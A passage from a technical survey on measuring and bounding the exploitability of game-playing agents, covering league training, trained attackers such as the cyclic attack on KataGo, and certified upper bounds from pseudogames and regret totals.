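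Huang and colleagues compared ten days of this training with ten days of their copy of AlphaStar's method on the same hardware. They then played both main agents against every player in the two leagues.

| | Copy of AlphaStar's method | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 21.6% | 78.4% |

One player beat the copied AlphaStar in 99% of games, so that agent was almost completely exploitable after ten days of training. This shows that an agent with a good average win rate can have a severe weakness, but the result doesn't apply directly to DeepMind's agent, which trained for 44 days with far more computing power. ROA-Star's worst win rate, 44%, is harder to interpret. Each pair played only 100 games, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the lowest of many such estimates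 tends to be lower than the true figure. The 44% also covers only players that the two leagues had already found.

Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star also played the same opponents repeatedly. After 50 days of training, it played three professionals 20 times each, over two sessions a week apart. The players could watch replays between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies. The agent won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues emphasise that its overall win rate never fell below 50%. But it had led every player early on, so it must have lost more than half of its remaining games against the two who drew level. These results are much better evidence than a ladder rating, and they suggest that the players were learning to beat the agent when the test ended.

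Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, wanted a league cheap enough to retrain whenever a game's designers change the rules. They worked on For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, and removed the league exploiters altogether. Their main exploiter can read the main agent's own estimates of how well it is doing. After each move that does not end the game, it receives the reward

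$$R'=R-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q_{\text{main}}(s',a),$$

where $R$ is the game's ordinary reward, $Q_{\text{main}}$ is the main agent's estimate of its prospects in the next position $s'$, $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ controls how much these estimates matter. The exploiter thus learns at once that a move has worried its opponent, instead of having to wait for the result of the duel.

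Over 100 hours, the league produced 16 exploiters that beat their target in at least 85% of duels, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters. In a separate comparison, the resulting main agent won 66% to 80% of its duels against main agents trained with three other kinds of exploiter. But the main agent's estimates are least useful where they miss a weakness in its own play, because the extra reward then steers the exploiter away from the winning line. Bairamian and colleagues keep $\alpha$ small because the estimates are inaccurate, and they acknowledge that the new reward may change which policy is best for the exploiter. The main agent also nearly always picks the move with the highest estimated value. Such a policy can't reach an equilibrium in a game where good play requires unpredictability, however good its exploiters are.

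*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a league for a different purpose, which is to train a poker agent to win as much as possible from weak opponents. The agent trains against a small league of its highest-rated past versions, a larger store of older versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as almost always raising or almost always folding. Part of its network reads all the earlier hands against the current opponent, so the agent can adapt during a session. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only in the league. It did about as well against weak players it had not trained against.

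To check that this did not make the agent itself vulnerable, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium policy and found that it came close to breaking even. That result is little evidence about exploitability, because in biased rock-paper-scissors every strategy breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, including always playing scissors, which loses 90% of its games to rock. Leduc poker is small enough for a computer to calculate the best response exactly, at least to an agent that ignores earlier hands. If the agent adapts, an opponent could also pretend to have a weakness for many hands and then punish the agent for adjusting to it. The hand-written test players cannot do this, since none of them responds to what the agent does over a session.

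## Testing a finished agent by training attackers against it

None of these leagues came with a proven upper bound on exploitability, so anyone who doubts a league-trained agent has to test it by attacking it. League exploiters also attack the agent during training, but it keeps learning from its losses. A finished agent no longer learns, so an attacker can search for its weaknesses for as long as the evaluator can pay for the compute.

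### How an attacker test works

The evaluator freezes everything that affects the agent's play, including the network's weights, the amount of search per move and any rules for passing or resigning. If the agent is a mixture of policies, the evaluator draws a new one for each game and hides the draw from the attacker. The attacker then trains against the frozen agent by reinforcement learning, often combined with search. After training, the evaluator picks one version of the attacker and measures its win rate in new games, half of them from each seat. New games are needed because the best of many training scores is partly luck.

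An attacker's win rate is hard to interpret without knowing its training compute, its access to the agent and both sides' search budgets. Training compute helps distinguish a trick that takes little training to find from a rival program that is simply stronger. Access can mean only playing games against the agent, querying its network on any position (grey-box access), or reading its weights. Search budgets matter because an agent that loses when it moves without searching may find the right defence when it looks further ahead.

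A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack gives no upper bound. If neither side has an advantage in the game, the lower bound is the attacker's win rate minus one half. An attacker that wins 81% of games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 0.31, out of a possible 0.5, subject to sampling error.

An attacker that wins 42% of games also gives no bound, since a copy of the agent with no further training would win 50%. It can still reveal a serious weakness if it plays very poorly against other opponents. The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained against the Go program KataGo, for example, are weak enough to lose to human amateurs.

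Exploitability is not very informative in Go. The game has no hidden information or chance, so some fixed policy is unexploitable, but nobody can compute it, and every existing program presumably loses to some line of play. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore also ask how much compute it takes to train an attacker that reaches a given win rate without searching more per move than the agent. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on that compute, since someone may later find an attack that needs less.

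### Checking attackers against exact answers

Timbers and colleagues tested their attack, approximate best response, on games small enough to calculate the right answer. Their attacker chooses its moves by tree search. It samples the opponent's hidden cards with the exact probabilities implied by the frozen policy and the play so far, tries out continuations, and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. This requires full access to the agent's policy and works only when the possible hidden cards are few enough to list.

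Against a player that moves at random, an attacker that stored its estimates in a lookup table found 97% of the possible gain in Liar's Dice and over 99% in Leduc poker. An attacker that used a neural network, which larger games require, found 94% and 86%. It therefore missed about a seventh of the possible gain in Leduc poker, even though that game has fewer than a thousand situations. The attack took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, where an exact calculation took 30 microseconds.

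An attacker trained against a specific agent can win far more against that agent than a strong general opponent does. When Timbers and colleagues played a nearly unexploitable policy against a highly exploitable Leduc poker agent, it won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

They also attacked three simple players in a much larger version of poker, with about $4\times10^{13}$ situations, where direct calculation gives the exact losses. For comparison, they ran local best response, a hand-designed poker attack that looks a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will keep calling.

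| Frozen player | Share of possible gain found by the learned attacker | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each attack failed badly against a player that the other did well against. An evaluator who runs several attacks can keep the largest lower bound. For these three players, taking the larger of the two bounds would have missed about 1% at most.

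In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. The attacker beat the network saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The later networks were still not strong, and the finished agent couldn't beat Stockfish, a public chess program, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed against the later networks because it never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from. In this case, testing the agent against an ordinary chess program revealed more about its weakness than training an attacker did.

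In Go, the same method found an effective attack however much the AlphaZero agent searched, although finding one took longer when the agent searched more. Wang and colleagues, citing a later version of the study, give the attacker's win rate as 90% against the agent without search and 65% when the agent examined 800 positions per move. The attacker had learned to exploit the scoring. Human players remove stones that can't escape capture before they count, whereas most computer versions of Go count every stone left on the board. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed in a position it wrongly judged to be won. Whether this weakness matters depends on the rules the agent will play under, so an evaluator has to look at how an attacker wins as well as how often.

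### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues give their attackers grey-box access to KataGo, which lets an attacker query KataGo's own network during tree search to predict its replies. The attacker starts as a random network, plays against the frozen program and learns only from its own moves. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman opponent, so it first plays early versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passes a threshold, the researchers move it to a later version and, after the last version, give KataGo more search.

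The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the scoring by luring KataGo into passing too early. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a much more serious weakness.

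In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker uses what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack. It places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as a human amateur would, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

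Extra search weakened the attack but did not stop it. KataGo's visits are roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman from 64 visits. The attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 84%.

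The attack used 2,223 GPU-days, each equal to one day on an Nvidia V100 processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%.

As far as the researchers know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had ever exploited this weakness. The researchers' handwritten attacks didn't work well against the patched program. But after the learned attacker found the method, one of the researchers, a Go expert, copied it from the game records and beat a highly ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

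### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, but the attack worked again after the attacker trained further.

Tseng and colleagues continued this contest. They retrained the cyclic attacker against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A different attacker won 91% at 512 visits using a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developers added positions from both attacks in February 2024. By May, the retrained cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%, and the other attacker lost all 200 test games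 at 512.

The researchers then trained another cyclic attacker against the May network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The additional training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's compute, and the total was 9% including the earlier attackers it built on. The published series ends with the May network. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them.

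Another defence was to change the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its main developer had suggested that it might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness.

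### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The third defence comes closest to a league. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. After nine rounds, they had a final defender and a ninth attacker that no defender had trained against.

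The final defender beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of games at moderate search. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two new attackers that had never played against the intermediate defenders. One of them, using under 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

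| Agent under attack | Attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the agent's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |
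| Final defender | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final defender | New attacker, early start | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Final defender | New attacker, later start | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The 26% for the ninth attacker includes 2,223 GPU-days for the original attack and 5,114 for nine rounds of retraining. The defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes KataGo's original training and every attacker it faced. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the defender's total. The vision transformer's share is also high because its attacker built on a much longer training run, while the program itself had only 563 GPU-days of training.

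The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defender, more than the ninth attacker did. The old network therefore gives the better lower bound on exploitability at that level of search, 0.16 against the attacker's 0.09. The ninth attacker's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits gives no bound, but it still reveals a weakness, because the attacker wins through captures that an amateur would easily prevent.

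### Why the defences failed, and how a league differs

The nine attackers used what looks to a human like almost the same trick. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, but someone who knows how to beat one version can beat the others. The defenders learned to counter each version they met without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues identify two gaps in the training: defences don't generalise efficiently from the attacks they are trained on, and the attacks aren't varied enough.

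They also suspect that the weakness originally came from self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to explore positions that would reveal it. That may explain why KataGo didn't discover the cyclic attack, but not why the defenders kept failing after training on thousands of examples. In double oracle terms, each new attacker was a better response that the population lacked, and adding it removed only a small part of the problem.

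Over the nine rounds, attack training took an average of 568 GPU-days per round, 18 times as much compute as defence training. At that rate, a hundred rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose faster ways to find attacks. They also suggest defences that keep learning after deployment, but a test of a frozen agent would then no longer describe the agent people face.

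AlphaStar's league differs from this procedure in ways that could matter. The Go researchers trained one attacker at a time, each starting from the previous one, so later attackers inherited earlier habits. AlphaStar's exploiters trained in parallel and often restarted from the imitation network. Its main agents also played against hundreds of saved players. Each Go defender played only the latest attacker, though its training data still included games from earlier rounds. Both groups of Go researchers suggest that population methods such as PSRO or AlphaStar's league may produce more robust agents than self-play, but neither group tested this or attacked AlphaStar.

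The Go experiment therefore doesn't show that a full league would fail. But it suggests that beating known opponents, a common piece of evidence for leagues, is weak evidence that an agent can resist new ones. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, much as a successful main agent beats the other players in its league, yet it lost most of its games to new attackers at 512 visits.

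### Attacks on league-trained agents in Street Fighter

The Street Fighter results in Zihan Ding's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, come from *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in which researchers trained an attacker against a league-trained agent. They built a benchmark from several fighting games and compared training methods on Street Fighter II, with both players using the same character. All the two-player methods started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The researchers then froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained an attacker against each, using the policy-gradient method PPO, until the attacker stopped improving.

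In this table, the first number in each pair is for the policy playing on the left of the screen, and the second is for the policy playing on the right.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
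| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Training against the built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

The paper defines "exploitability" as the attacker's win rate, so 94% corresponds to at least 0.44 on the scale where 0.5 is the maximum. Li and colleagues conclude that two-player training makes policies somewhat more robust than training against the built-in opponent alone. The evidence is modest, because the attackers won nearly every game against every method and the results varied by up to five percentage points across three runs. The right-hand league policy had a much higher Elo than the one from two independent learners and received about 14 times as much training, but its attacker won slightly more often.

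This league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, with one main agent and three exploiters for each side, and it learned without human games. On the right-hand side, the built-in opponent had a higher Elo than every trained policy. The results therefore show that a league structure is not enough to make an agent unexploitable, but they don't indicate how AlphaStar would do under attack. Testing that would require AlphaStar's frozen main agents and attackers with much more training time than the league's main exploiters had.

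### Making a failed attack more informative

Whether an attacker finds an exploit can depend on the network it starts from. Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from the KataGo network it was meant to beat, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Starting from a much weaker network, which had only just learned to beat KataGo without search, led to the two-stone trick. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against any defender that searched even a little. A tester who stopped there could have declared those defenders robust, but the ninth attacker later beat all of them at 4,096 visits.

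Several independent runs reduce this risk. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, all five runs in a set of five will still fail about 17% of the time. Runs that share a starting network or a learning algorithm are not independent, so they may all fail for the same reason.

The 30% in this example is made up, but an evaluator can estimate the real chance by planting weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on a poker player that always calls, where they knew how much the attacker should have found. For a stronger agent, the evaluator could alter a copy so that it plays a losing move in some rare position, then train attackers on the copy. If an attacker that is still exploring reaches that position once in a million games, it has a 90% chance of never seeing it in 100,000 training games. Planting weaknesses of different rarity would show roughly how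 rare a weakness must be before the attack misses it, though natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones for reasons other than rarity.

A curve of win rate against training compute is more useful than a final win rate alone, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the attacker has reached its limit. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they couldn't tell from the curve of one of their new attackers whether it had stalled for good or was about to make a similar jump.

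The curve can also mislead if the attacker learns to exploit the test itself. During training, the attacker with the two-stone trick began to drag games out until they hit the move limit, where the program scored unfinished positions as if they were final. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. Training targeted real weaknesses again only after the researchers counted such games as losses.

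Varying the agent's search budget also helps. Tseng and colleagues compared each attacker with a copy of the agent whose search stayed fixed, which served as a baseline for ordinary play. Giving the agent more search improved its results much less against the strongest attackers than against this copy.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did some of this well for Liar's Poker, a bidding game about the digits in the players' hidden hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, they trained an agent called Solly with R-NaD and attacked saved versions of it from every seat. In the three-player game, the attackers' average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. In the two-player game, an attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands, which is clear evidence that Solly is exploitable. Expert human players had won 52% of 100 hands, but that was too few hands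 to show whether they were better or worse than Solly.

Dewey and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They also tried an attacker with a network four times as wide, which did no better, and concluded that network size had not limited the first attacker. But both attackers used the same learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show whether an attacker that used a different algorithm, or searched ahead as Timbers and colleagues' does, would have won more.

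## Proving an upper bound on exploitability

Proving that an agent's exploitability is below some number requires accounting for every possible opponent, so training more attackers can never produce an upper bound. A computer can go through all the opponent's options in a small game, but in a larger one the evaluator needs an argument that covers most of those options without trying them.

### Exact best responses

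Once the agent is frozen, a program can find the best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decision points, it uses the agent's move probabilities to calculate how likely each hidden situation is, then keeps the move with the highest expected payoff. The expected payoff it computes for the start of the game is the most any opponent can earn on average.

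The same calculation works for a neural network. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for games with hidden information, describes querying the trained network at every decision point of the true game, saving its move probabilities, and computing exact best responses to the saved policy. This requires one query for every situation, including those that never came up in training. The result holds for the deployed agent only if the agent plays exactly as the saved policy does.

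Compact storage and faster algorithms make the calculation possible in somewhat larger games. Rudolph and colleagues store their five games in sequence form, which lists each player's own moves and observations instead of every combined history. This takes about a thousandth of the space the game trees would need. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives a method that can often avoid going through the full tree and that splits well across many processors. For two-player no-limit hold'em, researchers still rely on lower bounds. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), for example, trains an agent for the full game and tests it with local best response, the hand-designed poker attack.

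### Bounding the part that nobody has explored

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that proving an upper bound on exploitability in the full game doesn't always require the full tree. Their method expands the tree from the start of the game, and the evaluator chooses where to stop. Each stopping point becomes an endpoint with a lower bound $\alpha$ and an upper bound $\beta$ on player 1's payoff from there. If every game ends with a score between −1 and 1, then −1 and 1 are always valid bounds, though loose ones. The expanded part of the tree, together with its bounds, is called a pseudogame.

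A solver then solves the pseudogame twice. The first time, every unexplored endpoint pays $\alpha$, and the solution gives player 1 a strategy that secures some amount $\alpha^*$. The second time, every such endpoint pays $\beta$, and the solution gives player 2 a strategy that holds player 1 to at most $\beta^*$. The value of the full game lies between these two numbers, so

$$\alpha^*\le v\le\beta^*,\qquad e(\sigma_1)+e(\sigma_2)\le\beta^*-\alpha^*.$$

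The bound holds no matter how the players behave in the unexplored part. Player 1 could resign there at once and still get no less than $\alpha$. The pseudogame and the two strategies form a certificate, which anyone can check by computing each player's best response inside the pseudogame. This takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

Suppose two players are randomly assigned biased rock-paper-scissors with probability 95%, and an enormous, unexplored game with payoffs between −1 and 1 with probability 5%. Player 1 uses the equilibrium mixture in the first game, which secures 0. In the worst case it loses every time in the second, so it secures $0.05\times(-1)=-0.05$ overall. By the same reasoning, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 0.05. Player 1's exploitability is therefore at most the difference between these two bounds, 0.1. In general, if no opponent can reach the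 unexplored part with probability above 0.05, and the highest and lowest payoffs differ by 2, leaving that part out adds at most $0.05\times2=0.1$ to the bound on a player's exploitability.

The condition depends on which positions an opponent can bring about, not on how often they occur in ordinary play. If player 2, rather than chance, chose between the two games, it could enter the second one every time. Player 1's guarantee would then fall to −1 until someone explored that game. In the cyclic attack on KataGo, a practical example, the attacker could bring about positions that were probably rare in KataGo's self-play.

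Zhang and Sandholm also give a rule for where to explore next. Each player uses the strategy that would be best if the unexplored endpoints turned out in its favor, and the program expands the unexplored endpoints that this pair of strategies reaches. In the example where player 2 chooses, player 2 would assume it wins the second game and enter it, so the program would explore that game next. When the two optimistic strategies no longer reach any unexplored endpoint, the bound is zero and the certificate is exact. The program can stop earlier, once $\beta^*-\alpha^*$ is small enough.

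### When certificates are short

Perfect-information games have short certificates if we assume no chance events, alternating moves, and the same length and number of options per turn in every line of play. A proof that player 1 can secure a result only has to show one good move at each of player 1's turns and every possible reply. A game with 10 options per turn and 8 turns has 100 million final positions, but proofs for both players together need to cover only about 20,000 of them. The certificate's size grows with the square root of the game's size. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, and the square root of that is still about $10^{85}$.

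One-shot games, in which each player picks a policy without seeing anything, have short certificates for approximate equilibria. The sampling argument of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta shows that some small mixtures of policies are nearly unexploitable. A certificate only has to list the payoffs of the policies in each mixture against every policy available to the other player. With $2^{20}$ policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, some pair of 694-policy mixtures has a duality gap of at most 0.2. The certificate needs about 1.5 billion payoffs, or 0.13% of the full table. An exact certificate may still need the whole table, because some games have only one equilibrium and it uses every policy.

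Games with both hidden information and long sequences of moves may have no short certificate, even an approximate one. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, two players repeat matching pennies for $T$ rounds, each worth $1/T$. After each round, player 2 learns player 1's choice, but player 1 doesn't learn player 2's. If the game has $N$ final positions, a certificate for an error of $\varepsilon$ needs at least on the order of $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ nodes, which is almost the whole tree when $\varepsilon$ is small.

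Player 2 could exploit any pattern in player 1's choices, so player 1 must stay close to random throughout. Over 20 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.05$, player 1 must use at least 18 of the 20 possible bits of randomness. Its play therefore spreads thinly over most of the roughly one million possible sequences of choices, so no small part of the game tree contains most of its play. But Zhang and Sandholm prove that certificates are short when players learn little enough during the game. They also expect short certificates in many games like poker, where all bets are public and some equilibria use few policies.

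A short certificate can also be hard to find. In one example game, player 1 opens a lock by entering the right $n$ bits. If the code is wrong, player 2 chooses who wins. The certificate is the correct code, so its size is proportional to $n$, but a program that can only try codes needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts. Even with the full game tree available, finding a certificate within a logarithmic factor of the smallest one is NP-hard.

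In experiments on small games, Zhang and Sandholm's program found exact equilibria while leaving most of each game tree unexplored. The last column in this table gives the certificate's size after removing nodes that the proof didn't need.

| Game | Nodes in the full game | Share expanded | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
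| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids visible | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The share fell as the games grew, and it was smallest in games where both players could see everything. The version of Leduc poker tested has no limit on raises, so its tree is infinite. The sizes in the table count at most 12 raises in a row, and the program never had to search beyond that. These are still small games, however. Even if a certificate for limit Texas hold'em needed only 1% of the game's $10^{14}$ decision points, it would contain a trillion of them.

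### Certificates from playthroughs alone

The 2020 method assumes that the program can jump to any position and look up or freely sample the chance events there. Most game simulators only play from the beginning. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) removed that assumption. Its simulator plays complete games and returns the legal moves and valid payoff bounds at each position reached.

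After each game, the program adds the new positions to the pseudogame and updates how often each chance outcome has occurred. These frequencies are only estimates, so it widens the payoff bounds at a chance event $h$, in both directions, by the range of possible payoffs times

$$\rho(h)=\sqrt{\frac{|A_h|\ln2+\ln(t^2C_tn)}{2t_h}}.$$

Here $|A_h|$ is the number of possible outcomes, $t_h$ is the number of times the event has come up, $t$ is the total number of games, $C_t$ is the number of chance events found so far and $n$ is the number of players. For a single coin toss in a two-player game with payoffs from −1 to 1, the bounds are wider by 0.064 on each side after 10,000 games and by 0.008 after a million. After $t$ games, all the bounds are correct at once with probability at least $1-2/t^2$.

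Solving the whole pseudogame after every playthrough is slow, so a second version uses a regret minimiser, a learning rule that keeps each player's regret low. It makes one update per playthrough and keeps what it has learned when the pseudogame grows. After $t$ playthroughs, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(t)/t}$, up to game-dependent factors, so halving it takes a little more than four times as many playthroughs. The convergence proof for this version covers a modified bound that is not useful until the number of playthroughs reaches roughly the square of the number of nodes explored. In their experiments, Zhang and Sandholm used a simpler bound that is also valid but can fluctuate.

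No equally reliable method can beat this rate. In the proof, the player chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with a probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. If that probability differs from 1/2 by about $\sqrt{\log(t)/t}$, then $t$ trials aren't enough to tell which option is better with the required confidence, so a certificate with a smaller error bound would be wrong too often.

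The game-dependent factors can be large. For the version that solves each pseudogame exactly, the leading term in the bound on the expected error is $2C\sqrt{2M/t}$, where $C$ is the number of chance events explored and $M$ grows slowly with $t$. With 100 two-way chance events and payoffs between 0 and 1, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 375 million games. Zhang and Sandholm report that actual errors are usually well below the worst case. In Goofspiel with four cards (54,421 nodes) and Leduc poker with 13 ranks (166,366 nodes), every version reached a nontrivial bound in fewer games than the tree has nodes. A nontrivial bound can still be loose, since it only has to be below the full payoff range, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc.

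### Regret totals as a bound

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produces an upper bound as a by-product of solving a game. At every decision point $I$ and for every move $a$, it keeps a running total $R_I(a)$ of how much more the player would have earned there by always choosing $a$. Each round counts in proportion to the probability that chance and the opponent allow the game to reach $I$. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the largest positive totals at its decision points, so after $T$ rounds

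$$e(\bar\sigma_1)+e(\bar\sigma_2)\le\frac1T\sum_I\max\big(0,\max_aR_I(a)\big),$$

where the sum covers both players' decision points. The developer can read this bound from numbers that the solver already stores.

A bound is also available in advance, but it is much looser. According to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), the best known guarantee is that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The faster variant CFR+ often needs fewer rounds than it would if the number were proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

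The bound above requires both players to update at the same time. CFR+ updates them in turn, so its original correctness proof had a gap, which *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired by adding a term to the bound. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) had already used CFR+ on two-player limit hold'em, which they call "essentially weakly solved" in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processors, and the final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

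Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, extended such certificates to games that aren't zero-sum, where low regret alone doesn't imply a small gain from deviating. They added a correction for the difference between what the players earned during training and what their average strategies earn against each other. On variants of Leduc poker, their tightest certificate was typically within a factor of 1.4 of the true gain from deviating. All these bounds apply only to the average strategy the solver computed, and the solver needs an entry for every decision point. A league doesn't keep these regret totals, so its agents have no regret bound.

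### Smaller games and search during play

Abstraction makes a large game solvable by merging similar situations or leaving out some moves. A bound for the original game must account for the error this introduces. *CAP-DO* proves such a bound for the simple case of two games with the same policies. If no payoff differs by more than $\delta$ between the games, the duality gap of any pair of strategies differs by at most $2\delta$. An exact equilibrium of the simplified game would therefore have a gap of at most $2\delta$ in the original.

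The hard part is proving that $\delta$ is small. A slight change to one unit in a strategy game could turn a win into a loss, which changes the payoff by its full range. If the abstraction leaves out moves, the policies are no longer the same and the result doesn't apply. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) starts from a poker strategy with an exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind per game, but only against opponents who stick to the bet sizes in the abstraction. A finer abstraction doesn't reliably help, since refining the abstraction in toy poker games has sometimes produced a much more exploitable strategy. Zhang and Sandholm write that abstraction methods with guarantees don't scale to no-limit hold'em, and that the superhuman poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used abstraction without guarantees.

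Poker programs also refine their strategy during play. They start from a precomputed strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and solve the part they have reached in more detail. This can make them more exploitable. Suppose that against the blueprint, an opponent who enters this part can average 0.4 with a strong hand and −0.2 with a weak one. A new strategy might do better against the usual mix of hands but let the opponent average 0.1 with a weak hand. The opponent would then enter with weak hands more often.

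Safe subgame solving keeps refinement from increasing exploitability by limiting each of the opponent's hands to the value the blueprint allowed it. The solver adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, where the opponent can either take that value and stop, or play on. If the opponent can't gain by playing on with any hand, the refined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. This guarantee is relative, so it gives a numerical bound only if someone has already bounded the blueprint's exploitability.

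DeepStack, a program that beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, looks only a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. *DeepStack* (2017) proves that after $d$ such searches of $T$ rounds each, exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon_E,$$

where $\epsilon_E$ is the error in the estimates and $k$ and $j$ are constants that depend on the game. More computation shrinks the first term but not the second. Measuring $\epsilon_E$ would require knowing the equilibrium values that the network is there to estimate, so in the full game the theorem doesn't yield a number.

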